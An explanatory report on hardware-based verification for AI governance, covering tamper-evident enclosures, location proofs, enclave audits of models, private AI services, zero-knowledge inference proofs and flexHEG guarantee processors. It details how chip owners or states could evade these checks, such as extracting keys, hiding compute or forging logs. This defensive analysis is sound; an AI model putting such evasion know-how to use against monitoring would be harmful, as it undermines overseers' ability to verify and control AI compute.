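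Repairs may be a bigger problem than heat. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, training stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. Not all of these would have required someone to open a machine, but every repair that requires opening one gives the owner an excuse to break a seal.

Larger enclosures are easier to design, because they can follow the standard dimensions of a server rack, but they have to be opened more often. If each accelerator has a 1% chance per year of needing a repair, an enclosure around one accelerator has a 99% chance of staying shut for the year. For a rack of 72, the chance is only 0.99<sup>72</sup>, or about 48%. Operators could install spare accelerators and leave broken ones inside, much as solid-state drives contain spare memory. Using spares is simpler in Nvidia's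 racks, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one failure disrupts the routes between its neighbours. An attacker who breaches a large enclosure also gains access to many accelerators at once.

### Proving where a machine is

An ordinary attestation doesn't reveal a machine's location. The Ritual employee notes that he could run Google's published firmware in his basement and get a report that looked exactly like one from Google's data centre. Several projects are trying to add evidence of who has custody of the machine.

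Intel has specified a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a hosting company signs a statement that it controls a processor with a particular identity number. Resetting the processor creates a new number and cancels the old statement, which helps after a suspected key theft. The Ritual employee reported that Intel had not yet released the tools for these endorsements and that AMD had announced nothing similar. *TEE Anchor* also proposes that organisations vouch for individual machines.

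An alliance called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm that a machine is where its host claims. This is slow because they have to check each processor. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a separate paper, is the basis for a cryptographic version of this check, which would link the processor's attestation to a TPM, the security chip that records boot measurements. The alliance has adopted this version in its specification but had not deployed it when the Ritual employee reviewed the project.

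Most of these schemes ultimately rely on the hosting company's physical security. That suits a customer who trusts Google more than an unknown person with a server, but it fails if the host is the suspect. Under a treaty, the inspectorate itself would have to vouch for the machines. Its staff could record each chip's identity, seal the enclosure and sign a statement that expires before their next visit.

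Timing offers some evidence of location that doesn't depend on the host's word. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so:

**maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2**

A reply after 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres of the server. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so this limit is usually much looser, but it may be enough to identify a country. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen such servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Ansari considers the software version achievable in the near term.

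The test locates the key rather than the chip, so an owner who has extracted the key can leave it on a small computer near the timing server and move the chip anywhere. Location checks therefore need enclosures that protect the key. The checks themselves can't show whether anyone has opened the machine.

### Resisting all tampering, or detecting a lot of it

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* sets the highest standard. It assumes an attacker with unlimited money and skill, treats the manufacturer as another possible attacker, and aims for chips whose physical properties protect them from both. Ansari, Petrie and Aarne think governance can work with much weaker protection. Ansari wants cheating to cost companies and criminals more than complying, and wants tampering by states to leave evidence that inspectors can find.

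Nuclear safeguards have a similar aim. Inspectors try to notice if a state diverts enough material for a bomb, early enough for other governments to react, and don't claim to account for every gram. Petrie and Aarne also cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that made cheating less attractive without perfect verification. This is a poor precedent, because the convention has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it.

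Tamper evidence works best for rules that an owner can break only by using many machines, such as a limit on large training runs. As with altered chips, 299 random inspections would probably expose an owner who had opened 1% of the enclosures, provided that inspectors could recognise the damage. The owner would also need many people to keep quiet. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to involve only a few trusted employees, although dozens took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud. They think a state might use hundreds of specialists. A state might also have helped to design the enclosures and left a weakness that only it knew about.

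Inspections also have to be frequent. The hidden accelerators in Gloria Z's example needed about 100 days to reach a treaty's training threshold, so annual inspections would probably come too late.

An owner may need to tamper with only one machine to forge an attestation. Inspectors can limit the damage by counting the machines and accepting only one machine's worth of work from each key. To misrepresent many machines, the owner would then have to extract a key for each one, which again requires large-scale tampering.

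Tamper evidence is much less useful for protecting secrets. A thief who wants a model's weights needs to open only one machine, and finding the broken seal a month later doesn't get the weights back. So the enclosure has to erase its keys before the thief can reach them.

It also does little against a state that openly abandons a treaty, because such a state has no reason to hide broken seals. Only hardware that disables itself could then keep the accelerators within the agreed limits. The state could assign thousands of experts to defeat that hardware, and Petrie and Aarne think states can probably already defeat the best enclosures on the market, though nobody outside government knows what it would cost per device. For the next few years, a treaty could reasonably rely on seals and inspections to detect large-scale secret cheating, but not on enclosures to restrain a government that had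 openly stopped complying.

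## What attested hardware can show about AI systems today

Engineers have already used commercial processors to certify AI test results, lease out a model without revealing its weights, and answer phone users' questions privately. These systems rely on trusted execution environments (TEEs), so an owner willing to attack the hardware could defeat them, but a remote verifier can already use them to check for less determined cheating.

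### An audit inside an enclave

An auditor wants to keep test questions secret so that the developer can't train its model on them, and the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run the test without either side revealing its secret, and a prototype built on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves.

The developer supplies the weights, and the auditor supplies the questions and the scoring code after agreeing on both with a regulator. The software that runs the audit is public.

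1. The enclave starts the public software, generates a pair of keys, and publishes an attestation containing its measurements and public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation and encrypt their files so that only this enclave can open them.
3. The enclave hashes the files and runs the test in a sandbox, a compartment that stops either party's code from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
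4. The enclave publishes the overall score and a signed certificate in a transparency log, then shuts down.

The certificate states that a model with a certain hash got a certain score on a test with a certain hash. It reveals neither the weights nor the questions. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix leaves the score out of the signed data. A working version would have to include it, or somebody could attach a different score.)

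A second enclave then serves the model to the public. It loads the weights only if their hash matches the certificate, and it signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the score. A user who gets a harmful answer can prove to a regulator that the audited model produced it.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which cover multiple-choice questions, summaries of news articles, and attempts to provoke toxic answers. They had to compress the weights to 4 bits each to fit the model into the enclave, while the accelerator in the last column ran it at 16 bits.

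| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | Nvidia L40S accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using an accelerator. The enclave reduced speed by only about 10%, but it needed a larger rented machine, which more than doubled the price. Most of the remaining difference comes from running the model on an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times, but that figure matches the processor without an enclave. They expected an accelerator with its own TEE to reduce the overhead to about five times.

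Compression also weakens the certificate. The design lets the developer serve the original model based on the compressed version's score, with an extra attestation proving that the compressed version came from the original. But the two versions can behave differently, so a safety result for one is only rough evidence about the other.

Everyone involved also has to trust Amazon, which designed the enclaves and runs the machines. The parties could repeat the audit on hardware from several makers, so that each could rely on the attestation it trusted most. But a single broken enclave would then be enough to leak the weights and the questions.

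### Testing secret models with secret questions

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a similar test that staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute tried on an Nvidia H100 in 2024. OpenMined is a non-profit that writes software for computing on other people's private data. The test used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a biology dataset, so neither side risked revealing a real secret.

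Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outside evaluators tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights, and Google couldn't see their prompts. One evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing. It used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that MLCommons, an industry benchmark group, had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

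*Double Blind Evals*, a technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), describes a setup in which no code runs until both the company and the evaluator have approved it, because inference code could copy the evaluator's prompts and send them out. The company may redact parts of its code if those parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data anywhere.

The pilot fell short of this design. Gemini's software depends on unpublished Google functions, and replacing them would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also can't reproduce the operating system builds because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

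Google therefore owned the model, hosted the machine, wrote the uninspected code and checked the evidence. The pilot protects well against Google accidentally training on the prompts, one of the pilot's main aims, but much less well against a company that sets out to cheat. Trask and colleagues disclose all these gaps and plan to work on them. They also found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

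The pilot also had no equivalent of the second enclave in *Attestable Audits*. Someone using Gemini today can't confirm that the answers come from the weights AVERI tested.

A larger test suggests that the technique can work on bigger models. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) of Tinfoil describe a test that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran on a platform Tinfoil sells. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, across eight Nvidia H200 accelerators. It also recorded the model's activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, which auditors can't get through an ordinary public interface.

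Confidential computing slowed this work by about a third, compared with 5–7% for ordinary inference. The recording tool caused most of the difference. An accelerator normally stores the hundreds of operations that produce a token and replays them on a single instruction from the main processor. The tool prevents this, so the processor must send each operation separately over an encrypted connection. A one-third slowdown is acceptable for an audit, and McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better tool could avoid much of it.

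Governments have been more cautious. In March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined on confidential evaluations, but NIST's announcement, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), contains only plans and no results.

### A leased model with an off-switch

A company that leases out a model has to protect it for months on somebody else's machines. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes how the institute and Mithril Security, a start-up, demonstrated this by putting a model in an Intel SGX enclave on the borrower's computer. The borrower could use the model but not read its weights. The owner got a reliable record of how much the borrower used the model and an off-switch that the borrower couldn't remove.

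The Future of Life Institute suggests that the United States could lease advanced models to its allies this way while keeping the allies' data private. It acknowledges that the demonstration ran on ordinary Intel processors, which limited its speed, and that some hardware attacks still needed to be addressed.

Those attacks are a bigger problem here than in an audit, because the borrower has the machine. Equipment costing less than $1,000 can now break SGX, and a borrower who extracted the weights could run the model elsewhere, without the meter or the off-switch. The borrower also controls the network connection, so the off-switch works only if the enclave stops whenever it loses contact with the owner. An ally might honour the arrangement, but the hardware wouldn't force it to.

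### Private AI services as public tests

Apple, Meta, Google and Tinfoil all run services where they promise to process users' requests without being able to read them. The user's device checks an attestation before it sends a request, as it does with WhatsApp. These services test attestation under commercial conditions, with real users and frequent software updates.

| Service | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
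|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Whether a server's software appears in Apple's public log | Apple's chips, and the Apple device that does the checking |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Whether the software appears in a log signed by Cloudflare, and what two outside audits found | That the binaries match the source code, and AMD's and Nvidia's hardware |
| Google's Private AI Compute | The published summary of an outside security review | The parts that the reviewers left out |
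| Tinfoil | Whether the software matches a configuration in a public repository | The processors and accelerators |

Ten consultants from NCC Group (2025) spent a total of 100 person-days reviewing Google's service. They examined the overall design, the encrypted channels and the platform for Google's own accelerators. They did not examine the AMD-based confidential computing platform or the phone apps, although users' privacy depends on both. Leaving such components out of a review is risky, because the auditors of WhatsApp's service found serious flaws in how its software and phones carried out the checks.

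In each of these services, the company being checked normally also supplies the app or tool that does the checking. A regulator could write its own tool. Gloria Z points out that an auditor would do almost exactly what a user's device already does, so a company could let the auditor request attestations from all its servers.

The companies designed these services to prove that they can't read messages, not to prove which model is answering. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a workshop on AI verification, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically feasible and commercially useful.

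### Accurate, compliant and complete

In the scheme Gloria Z describes, a company keeps a log of declarations. Each one records that a certain server ran model M on a certain input at a certain time and produced a certain output, with hashes in place of the private data. The declarations must be accurate, comply with the rules, and cover everything the company's chips did.

| Requirement | For the claim "this data centre serves only model M, behind safety filter F" | What attestation contributes |
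|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Each declaration gives the model and the amount of computing truthfully | Strong evidence, if the attested software writes the declarations |
| Compliance | M is an approved model, and every request and answer passes through F | Evidence of which code ran, which people still have to read |
| Completeness | No chip does anything that the log leaves out | Very little |

An inaccurate declaration might name the wrong model or overstate how much computing the work took. For example, a company secretly training a model might overstate the computing its ordinary inference took, to explain why its chips were busy. Attested software that measures and records its own work makes both kinds of false declaration much harder.

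An auditor can check that every request passes through the filter without reading users' conversations. *Auditor in a Box*, a forum post about a prototype that runs on Tinfoil's platform, extends this to questions about stored conversations. The company keeps its logs encrypted with a key that only an enclave holds. The company and its customer sign a plan that specifies what an open AI model in the enclave may look for, and the enclave can limit its answer to a single bit, such as yes or no.

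The model in the enclave is a weak point because anyone can download the same open model and practise until they find text that makes it give the wrong answer. The developers suggest choosing among several models at random, so that the same text would have to work on all of them. Their prototype isn't secure yet, because anyone can sign in as either party.

### How quickly 1% adds up

Completeness is difficult because a small hidden share of a large data centre is still a lot of computing. The sum behind Gloria Z's example, with 10,000 chips at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a treaty threshold of 10<sup>24</sup>, goes like this:

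- The whole data centre performs 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second.
- A hidden 1% performs 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second.
- It reaches the threshold in 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days.

Gloria Z rounds this to 100 days. Chips rarely reach their rated speed in practice, and at 40% of that speed the hidden share would take about 289 days to reach the threshold. The same share of a data centre with 100,000 chips could reach it ten times faster, in under 12 days at full speed. To be sure that the smaller data centre stayed below the threshold for a year, a verifier would have to account for about 99.7% of its capacity.

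Attestation can't provide that kind of accounting, because it doesn't reveal a second virtual machine running beside the approved one. The operator could also give an accelerator to the approved virtual machine, let it produce its report, and then restart the accelerator for another use. Requesting reports often and at unpredictable times would make this harder, but wouldn't reveal a chip the company had never declared.

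A verifier could compare the declarations with other evidence, such as the data centre's electricity use or the activity counters built into its chips. The counters pose a privacy risk, because researchers have used them to extract secrets from TEEs. Gloria Z concludes that nobody has a settled design for checking that the declarations are complete. Network taps and repeated computations may help.

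*Auditor in a Box* relies on people instead. An independent auditor would get access to a company's internal systems, set up automatic checks in an enclave, and return periodically to confirm that the checks were still connected to the real service. The auditor could also look for activity that bypassed them. This is probably the most practical option for a company that cooperates, but a person is unlikely to notice activity that uses 1% of a large data centre's capacity.

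### Proofs that don't depend on the chip

A verifier who doesn't trust any chip maker could ask for a zero-knowledge proof. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. For each answer, it then produces a short proof that the answer came from those weights. The verifier can check the proof on any computer and learns nothing else about the weights. Forging a proof would require breaking the cryptography, so extracting a key from a chip wouldn't help.

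These proofs used to be far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the well-known system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model. Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares them by proving time per parameter and token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

| System | Model | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Hides the weights? |
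|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 30.2 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.48 to 0.75 | No |
| FlashProve | A larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token | 0.56 | Yes |

Some of the improvement comes from faster accelerators. At Sable's rate, proving 1,000 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter model takes 15 to 25 seconds. Proving is still very slow without an accelerator. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports 57 tokens a minute on an ordinary processor for a model with 0.27 billion parameters.

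Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an H100 working at its rated speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second needs at least 0.002 picoseconds per parameter. By this rough calculation, FlashProve takes about 280 times as long on an H100 as running the model does, or a little over 100 times as long if the chip achieves 40% of its rated speed. Confidential computing adds a few percent to the running time, and Nvidia describes the slowdown on its newer Blackwell Ultra accelerators as minimal (these are the company's own measurements). Proofs are therefore practical for a small random sample of answers but not for everything a data centre does.

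Another method needs less computation but provides less certainty. The company commits to every intermediate number in the model's calculation, and the verifier asks to see the numbers along a randomly chosen path through the network. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports that the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds. Each check covers only part of the calculation, so it could miss a small alteration, and the company has to reveal the weights along the path.

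Even a perfect proof that M produced every answer the company declared wouldn't establish completeness, because the company could still be running another model whose answers it never declares.

### Will demand for privacy pay for governance tools?

AI companies are unlikely to welcome expensive inspection equipment, but Gloria Z argues that they may build much of it anyway because customers will pay for privacy. An AI service that can prove it doesn't read its users' messages needs attested accelerators, auditable software and public logs, all of which a regulator could reuse. Governments would then add a checklist to existing systems instead of asking companies to sacrifice profit.

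There is some evidence of demand for these services. Besides the four above, TikTok has developed Private Verifiable Compute, which Sun and Guzzo presented at a conference in June (*Private AI*, 2026). Anthropic has published a reference design for confidential inference. Google Cloud quotes a customer that handles sensitive work discussions and needed signed attestations from both the processor and the accelerator. That quote is weak evidence because it comes from a seller's website, but companies wouldn't keep building these systems if they expected no demand.

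The argument works well for accuracy and fairly well for compliance, because a customer who wants to know which software handles a message is asking nearly the same question as a regulator. It doesn't work for completeness, because someone who sends a private message cares about the server that receives it and has no reason to pay for evidence about the other machines in the building. A company could run a flawless private service on a tenth of its chips and disclose nothing about the rest, which might be running all its training.

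Commercial demand also does little to make hardware secure against its owner, and it has not led Intel or AMD to defend their server chips against physical attacks. Gloria Z accepts that companies gain little from resisting a hostile state, and expects some to neglect routine work such as revoking compromised keys. Governments that want complete declarations, or hardware that its owner can't subvert, will have to require them by law or pay for them.

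## Processors that check rules on AI chips

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the most detailed proposal for hardware that can enforce agreed rules on its owner. Each AI chip, or group of chips, would share a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor that monitors the chip's work. This processor could certify that the work followed the rules, or block work that didn't.

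### From Dalrymple's idea to the 2025 reports

David Dalrymple originally imagined chips that would enforce rules agreed by many governments, without outside supervision. The chips would have no software bugs and nobody could tamper with them, so no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The rules would also limit what future rules could require, so that no later update could make the chips report on their owners.

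ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned three reports on the idea, dated April 2025. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which Dalrymple helped to write, concluded that early versions could not achieve his original vision. A chip can't detect malicious intent, because searching for flaws in a program is the same computation whether the user plans to repair or exploit them. New hardware is also unlikely to be flawless, so inspectors would have to visit it, which would require a register of owners and locations. Limiting future rules would require formally defining terms such as "back door" in firmware that nobody could ever correct.

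The reports therefore broadened the concept. In its mildest form, a flexHEG device only issues signed certificates about the chip's past work, and the owner decides whether to share them. An owner could instead commit its chips to rules for a fixed period and prove to a rival that it had done so, perhaps in exchange for the same commitment. In the strictest form, the device enforces rules that other people set. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for issuing certificates, but enforcement requires one that disables the chip when somebody breaks in.

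In their technical report, Petrie and Aarne propose keeping the guarantee processor simple enough for outsiders to audit, perhaps by starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra. Processors from different manufacturers could also run the same checks and vote on the result.

But the job may be too big for a simple processor. Ideally, the processor could repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator. Even a 192nd of the older H100's speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second is about 5 × 10<sup>12</sup>, roughly 15,000 times what the open processor in Huang's Baochip-1x could do at one operation per clock cycle. Petrie and Aarne accept that a slower processor might be enough, but a faster one will be harder to audit.

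### Four ways to add it

Engineers could build the guarantee processor into new accelerators, attach it to existing ones, or implement its functions in firmware or software on chips that data centres already have.

| Method | Security | Access to data | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the chip or its circuit board | Strongest, because an attacker would have to alter signals inside the chip | Best | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier work |
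| Retrofitted part | An attacker may be able to disconnect or bypass it, so it needs a good enclosure | From power use alone to all network traffic, depending on the part | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
| New firmware | Depends on the chip's existing defences, and outsiders can't easily audit it | Potentially very good | Shorter than for new chips, but the chip's maker has to help |
| Software in a trusted execution environment | Weak against an owner with physical access | Whatever the software records | Shortest |

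The software method also can't enforce rules on future use. It can prove what happened on a particular occasion, but the owner can later run different software without the checks.

Firmware can enforce rules on accelerators with secure boot, but an attacker with physical access may be able to make the chip skip the firmware signature check. Nvidia's accelerators reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors for internal tasks, and one of them has access to everything on the chip, including its memory controllers. That processor could monitor the accelerator very closely, but outsiders would have to trust Nvidia's closed design.

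The range of 3.7 to 7.9 years for the built-in version is the sum of two estimates. Petrie and Aarne thought manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading accelerators. To this they added 2.7 to 3.9 years, the research institute Epoch AI's estimate of how long a new generation of accelerators takes to make the old one useless for frontier development. The total time is counted from when a manufacturer begins serious work, and it would be longer if companies slowed their purchases of new chips.

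### The 2027 target

Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027. Companies planned enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030, and the most consequential AI systems might run on that hardware even if those systems arrived several years later.

The built-in version could not have met this target, according to the reports' figures. A manufacturer that started in April 2025 would have displaced older chips around the end of 2028 at the earliest. One that started in October 2026 would do so between mid-2030 and late 2034. Retrofits had a better chance. The estimate of 2 to 4 years, counted from April 2025, gives 2027 to 2029, but it assumed a well-funded project and easy integration. In April 2026, Ansari still classed flexHEG as a research project. Large-scale deployment in 2027 now looks very unlikely, although a small trial might be possible.

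### The interlock

A guarantee processor that relies on reports from the accelerator beside it is only as trustworthy as that accelerator, which may contain a hidden circuit. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, a component that sits on the only path into and out of the accelerator. All data and instructions pass through it, so the guarantee processor can read any program the accelerator receives and any result it sends out.

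The interlock also encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure. A group of accelerators would connect like this:

1. The operator declares which accelerators will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices on its list, either in a local table or by asking an outside authority for permission.
3. It generates a random key for the data that it will send, and encrypts copies of this key for the approved recipients.
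4. The recipients decrypt the key and can then read the data.

An accelerator outside the declared group has no key, so it cannot decrypt the group's traffic. This gives the guarantee processors a reliable record of which machines are working together. The same mechanism could also enforce a limit on the size of the group.

The interlock lets the verifier treat the accelerator as a black box. In the data centre that claims to serve only model M behind filter F, the guarantee processor could hold the key to M's weights and block any answer that hadn't gone through F. A hidden circuit in the accelerator might still corrupt the answers, but it couldn't use the normal connections to send users' messages to a machine outside the approved group. It could only try to hide them in legitimate traffic or signal some other way, such as by varying its power consumption.

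Encryption takes work, and the amount depends on which connection the interlock controls. Petrie and Aarne made rough estimates for the H100.

| Connection | Data per second | Encryption work as a share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, the route to the main processor and the wider network | 128 gigabytes | About 0.5% |
| NVLink, the fast links between nearby accelerators | 900 gigabytes | About 3% |
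| The accelerator's own memory | 3,000 gigabytes | About 11% |

Dedicated circuits could reduce these figures. They also needn't delay the data much, because the usual cipher can do most of its computation before the data arrives.

### Why network cards are good candidates

The reports' preferred place for an early interlock is the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Traffic between distant accelerators already passes through it, and modern cards contain their own processors and encryption circuits that handle up to 100 gigabytes a second. The cards can also read an accelerator's memory directly. Amazon uses its own cards to isolate customers from one another and planned to install them in its Nvidia Blackwell racks, so the card can be replaced without a new accelerator.

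In one of Nvidia's large racks, however, 72 accelerators communicate through NVLink, so the network cards can monitor only traffic between racks. The enclosure might therefore have to surround the whole rack, with the guarantee processors treating the 72 accelerators as a single black box. Checking what happened inside it would require reading the accelerators' memory over PCIe, and a sophisticated owner might be able to fake the replies. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing mode also blocked other companies' devices from reading that memory.

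Large cloud companies have built their own network hardware and management systems around these cards, so replacing them would be expensive. The module that manages a server's power and start-up would be easier to replace, but it isn't on the main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings.

### Counting operations across many accelerators

Some proposed rules limit how many arithmetic operations developers may use to train a model. Suppose a company says that it uses 20% of its data centre for training and 80% for answering customers, but secretly uses all of it for one training run. The company's own accounts would not reveal this. Petrie and Aarne sketch a way for interlocks to count every operation that could have contributed to a result.

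Each accelerator first powers off long enough to lose any stored data. Its interlock then creates a new identity number and a log with a count of zero. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its whole log. The receiving interlock adds any accelerators missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for the others.

In the example below, accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. The last column shows what would happen if each accelerator kept only a single total.

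| Event | A's log | B's log | Single total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 | A has 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 | B has 2,000 |
| B does 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | B has 3,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A has 5,000 |

The logs give the correct total of 3,000. The single total counts A's first 2,000 operations twice, because B's figure already includes them and A has no way to detect this. The logs are small, at about 30 megabytes for a million accelerators.

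When the finished model leaves the system, the guarantee processor signs a certificate containing the log. It can also sign a simpler statement that training took fewer than a certain number of operations, which reveals less about the company's methods.

Outside data is an obvious loophole. A company could train a model up to the limit, save it, and load it into a "new" run disguised as training data. The interlock therefore records a hash of everything that enters. An auditor could examine the data and vouch for that hash, or the rules could require proof that the data had existed for several months. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a three-month wait, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne say 30, apparently because they count ten waits.)

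Petrie and Aarne suggest that a delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop two runs from secretly exchanging results while both are in progress, because training normally requires constant communication. That may be optimistic, since Ansari mentions a training run called INTELLECT-1 whose machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. A five-second delay would add about 0.2% to that interval. Developers have so far used such infrequent exchanges for models of up to 10 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether this approach can keep up with frontier training.

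### How a false count would come to light

The counting scheme assumes that each interlock can determine how many operations its accelerator has performed. The interlock could read the accelerator's built-in counters, derive the number from the instructions the accelerator receives, or estimate it roughly from power consumption. A malicious accelerator could falsify the counters or perform more operations than its instructions specify.

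A separate proposal in the same report, compute graph declaration, would help check the number. The developer declares each operation, for example that the accelerator multiplied one block of numbers by another and stored the result in a third. The guarantee processor picks a few numbers from the result at random, recomputes them from the declared inputs, and compares them with the numbers in memory. If the accelerator had done undeclared training on a block, the stored numbers would no longer follow from the declared inputs.

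If 1% of the numbers are false, 299 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a mismatch, according to the sampling formula for inspecting chips. A developer who falsified only a few numbers would probably go undetected, but hiding a large training run would normally require falsifying many more. The checks must be unpredictable, and the guarantee processor must be able to read the real memory and allow for small rounding differences.

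In the example of the company that secretly used its whole data centre for training, the model's log would list accelerators that the company had said were serving customers, so nobody would need to catch a false number. If the company kept those accelerators out of the log by bringing in their results from outside, it would have no explanation for the hashes of that data.

Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator performs ten operations a second and that the declaration for each operation takes one kilobyte. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte of declarations every second, which no single guarantee processor could store for long. Answering users' requests could produce far more, because a single token can take hundreds of operations. The guarantee processors would therefore have to share the analysis and keep summaries.

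The counting scheme also leaves out some computation that arguably should count. If an accelerator generates many versions of a piece of synthetic training text and never sends any of them, that computation doesn't appear in the final model's log.

A more serious weakness is that one compromised device could hide the work of many others. Someone who extracted a guarantee processor's key could pass a nearly finished model through that processor and attach a false log with a count close to zero. The verifier would need other evidence to detect this, such as a record of which devices sent data to which.

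Even so, guarantee processors could help with completeness, which ordinary attestation does very little to establish. Each processor could issue a record of everything its accelerator did, including idle time. Petrie and colleagues suggest adding up these records and comparing the total with the data centre's full capacity. In the earlier example of 10,000 accelerators, an operator couldn't secretly use 1% of them, because it would have to provide records of the work those 100 did or proof that they were idle. Inspectors would still need a reliable list of the chips that exist.

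### Chips that need a licence

Offline licensing is a simpler way to enforce rules. The chip works only while it has a valid licence, which is a message signed by a regulator or another authority. The licence expires after a certain time or amount of computation, and the owner then has to get a new one. The owner can bring the new licence into the data centre on a memory stick, so the chip needs no internet connection.

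An expiring licence works as an off-switch even if the owner blocks all outside messages, and it can also force updates. If each licence specifies the oldest acceptable version of the rules, a chip whose owner refuses to install a newer version will eventually stop running. A shorter licence makes changes take effect sooner but gives operators more paperwork. Petrie and Aarne use three months as an example length.

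Ansari compares three designs for the necessary meters and locks:

- **Thousands of small locks spread across the chip.** In a design by James Petrie, each lock checks licences for itself and controls a small piece of essential circuitry. With 10,000 locks of at most 40,000 transistors each, they would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of them, but Ansari doubts that such small circuits leave enough room for protection against power measurements and voltage attacks.
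- **One guarantee processor in an enclosure.** This is easier to protect physically, but an attacker who defeats it has defeated the whole system.
- **The counters that H100s already contain.** These are the cheapest option and the weakest, because engineers designed them for finding bugs and the firmware can access them.

Ansari would use existing counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. This seems sensible because a domestic regulator can also search offices and question staff.

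The choice of what a chip does when its licence expires is partly political. The chip could stop completely, or slow to 1% of its normal speed, as in a design by the research organisation RAND. Petrie and colleagues also discuss a permanent minimum of computing, such as letting small groups of chips run anything, so that whoever issues licences can't cut an owner off completely. But if the minimum is permanent, nobody can fix a loophole in it without the owner's consent.

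### Prototypes, money and open questions

The only flexHEG prototype by April 2025 took detailed measurements of an accelerator's power consumption. These measurements are useful evidence because faking them requires physical changes, but the prototype does far less than an interlock that reads and encrypts all traffic. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on the software version, which uses trusted execution environments to record how a model was trained.

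ARIA paid for the reports. Petrie and Aarne estimated that an independent programme to build a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the enclosure, the processor, the language for declaring operations and the automatic checks add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts. That is two to four times the effort that went into seL4, which sounds optimistic for a system that includes new hardware and has to resist attacks by governments.

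Specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy discussed related ideas at a workshop in August 2024, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the questions that remained. Several are about measurement. Nobody knows which signals best distinguish AI work from other computing when the operator is trying to disguise it. It is also unclear how to check a training dataset when each accelerator handles only a small part of it.

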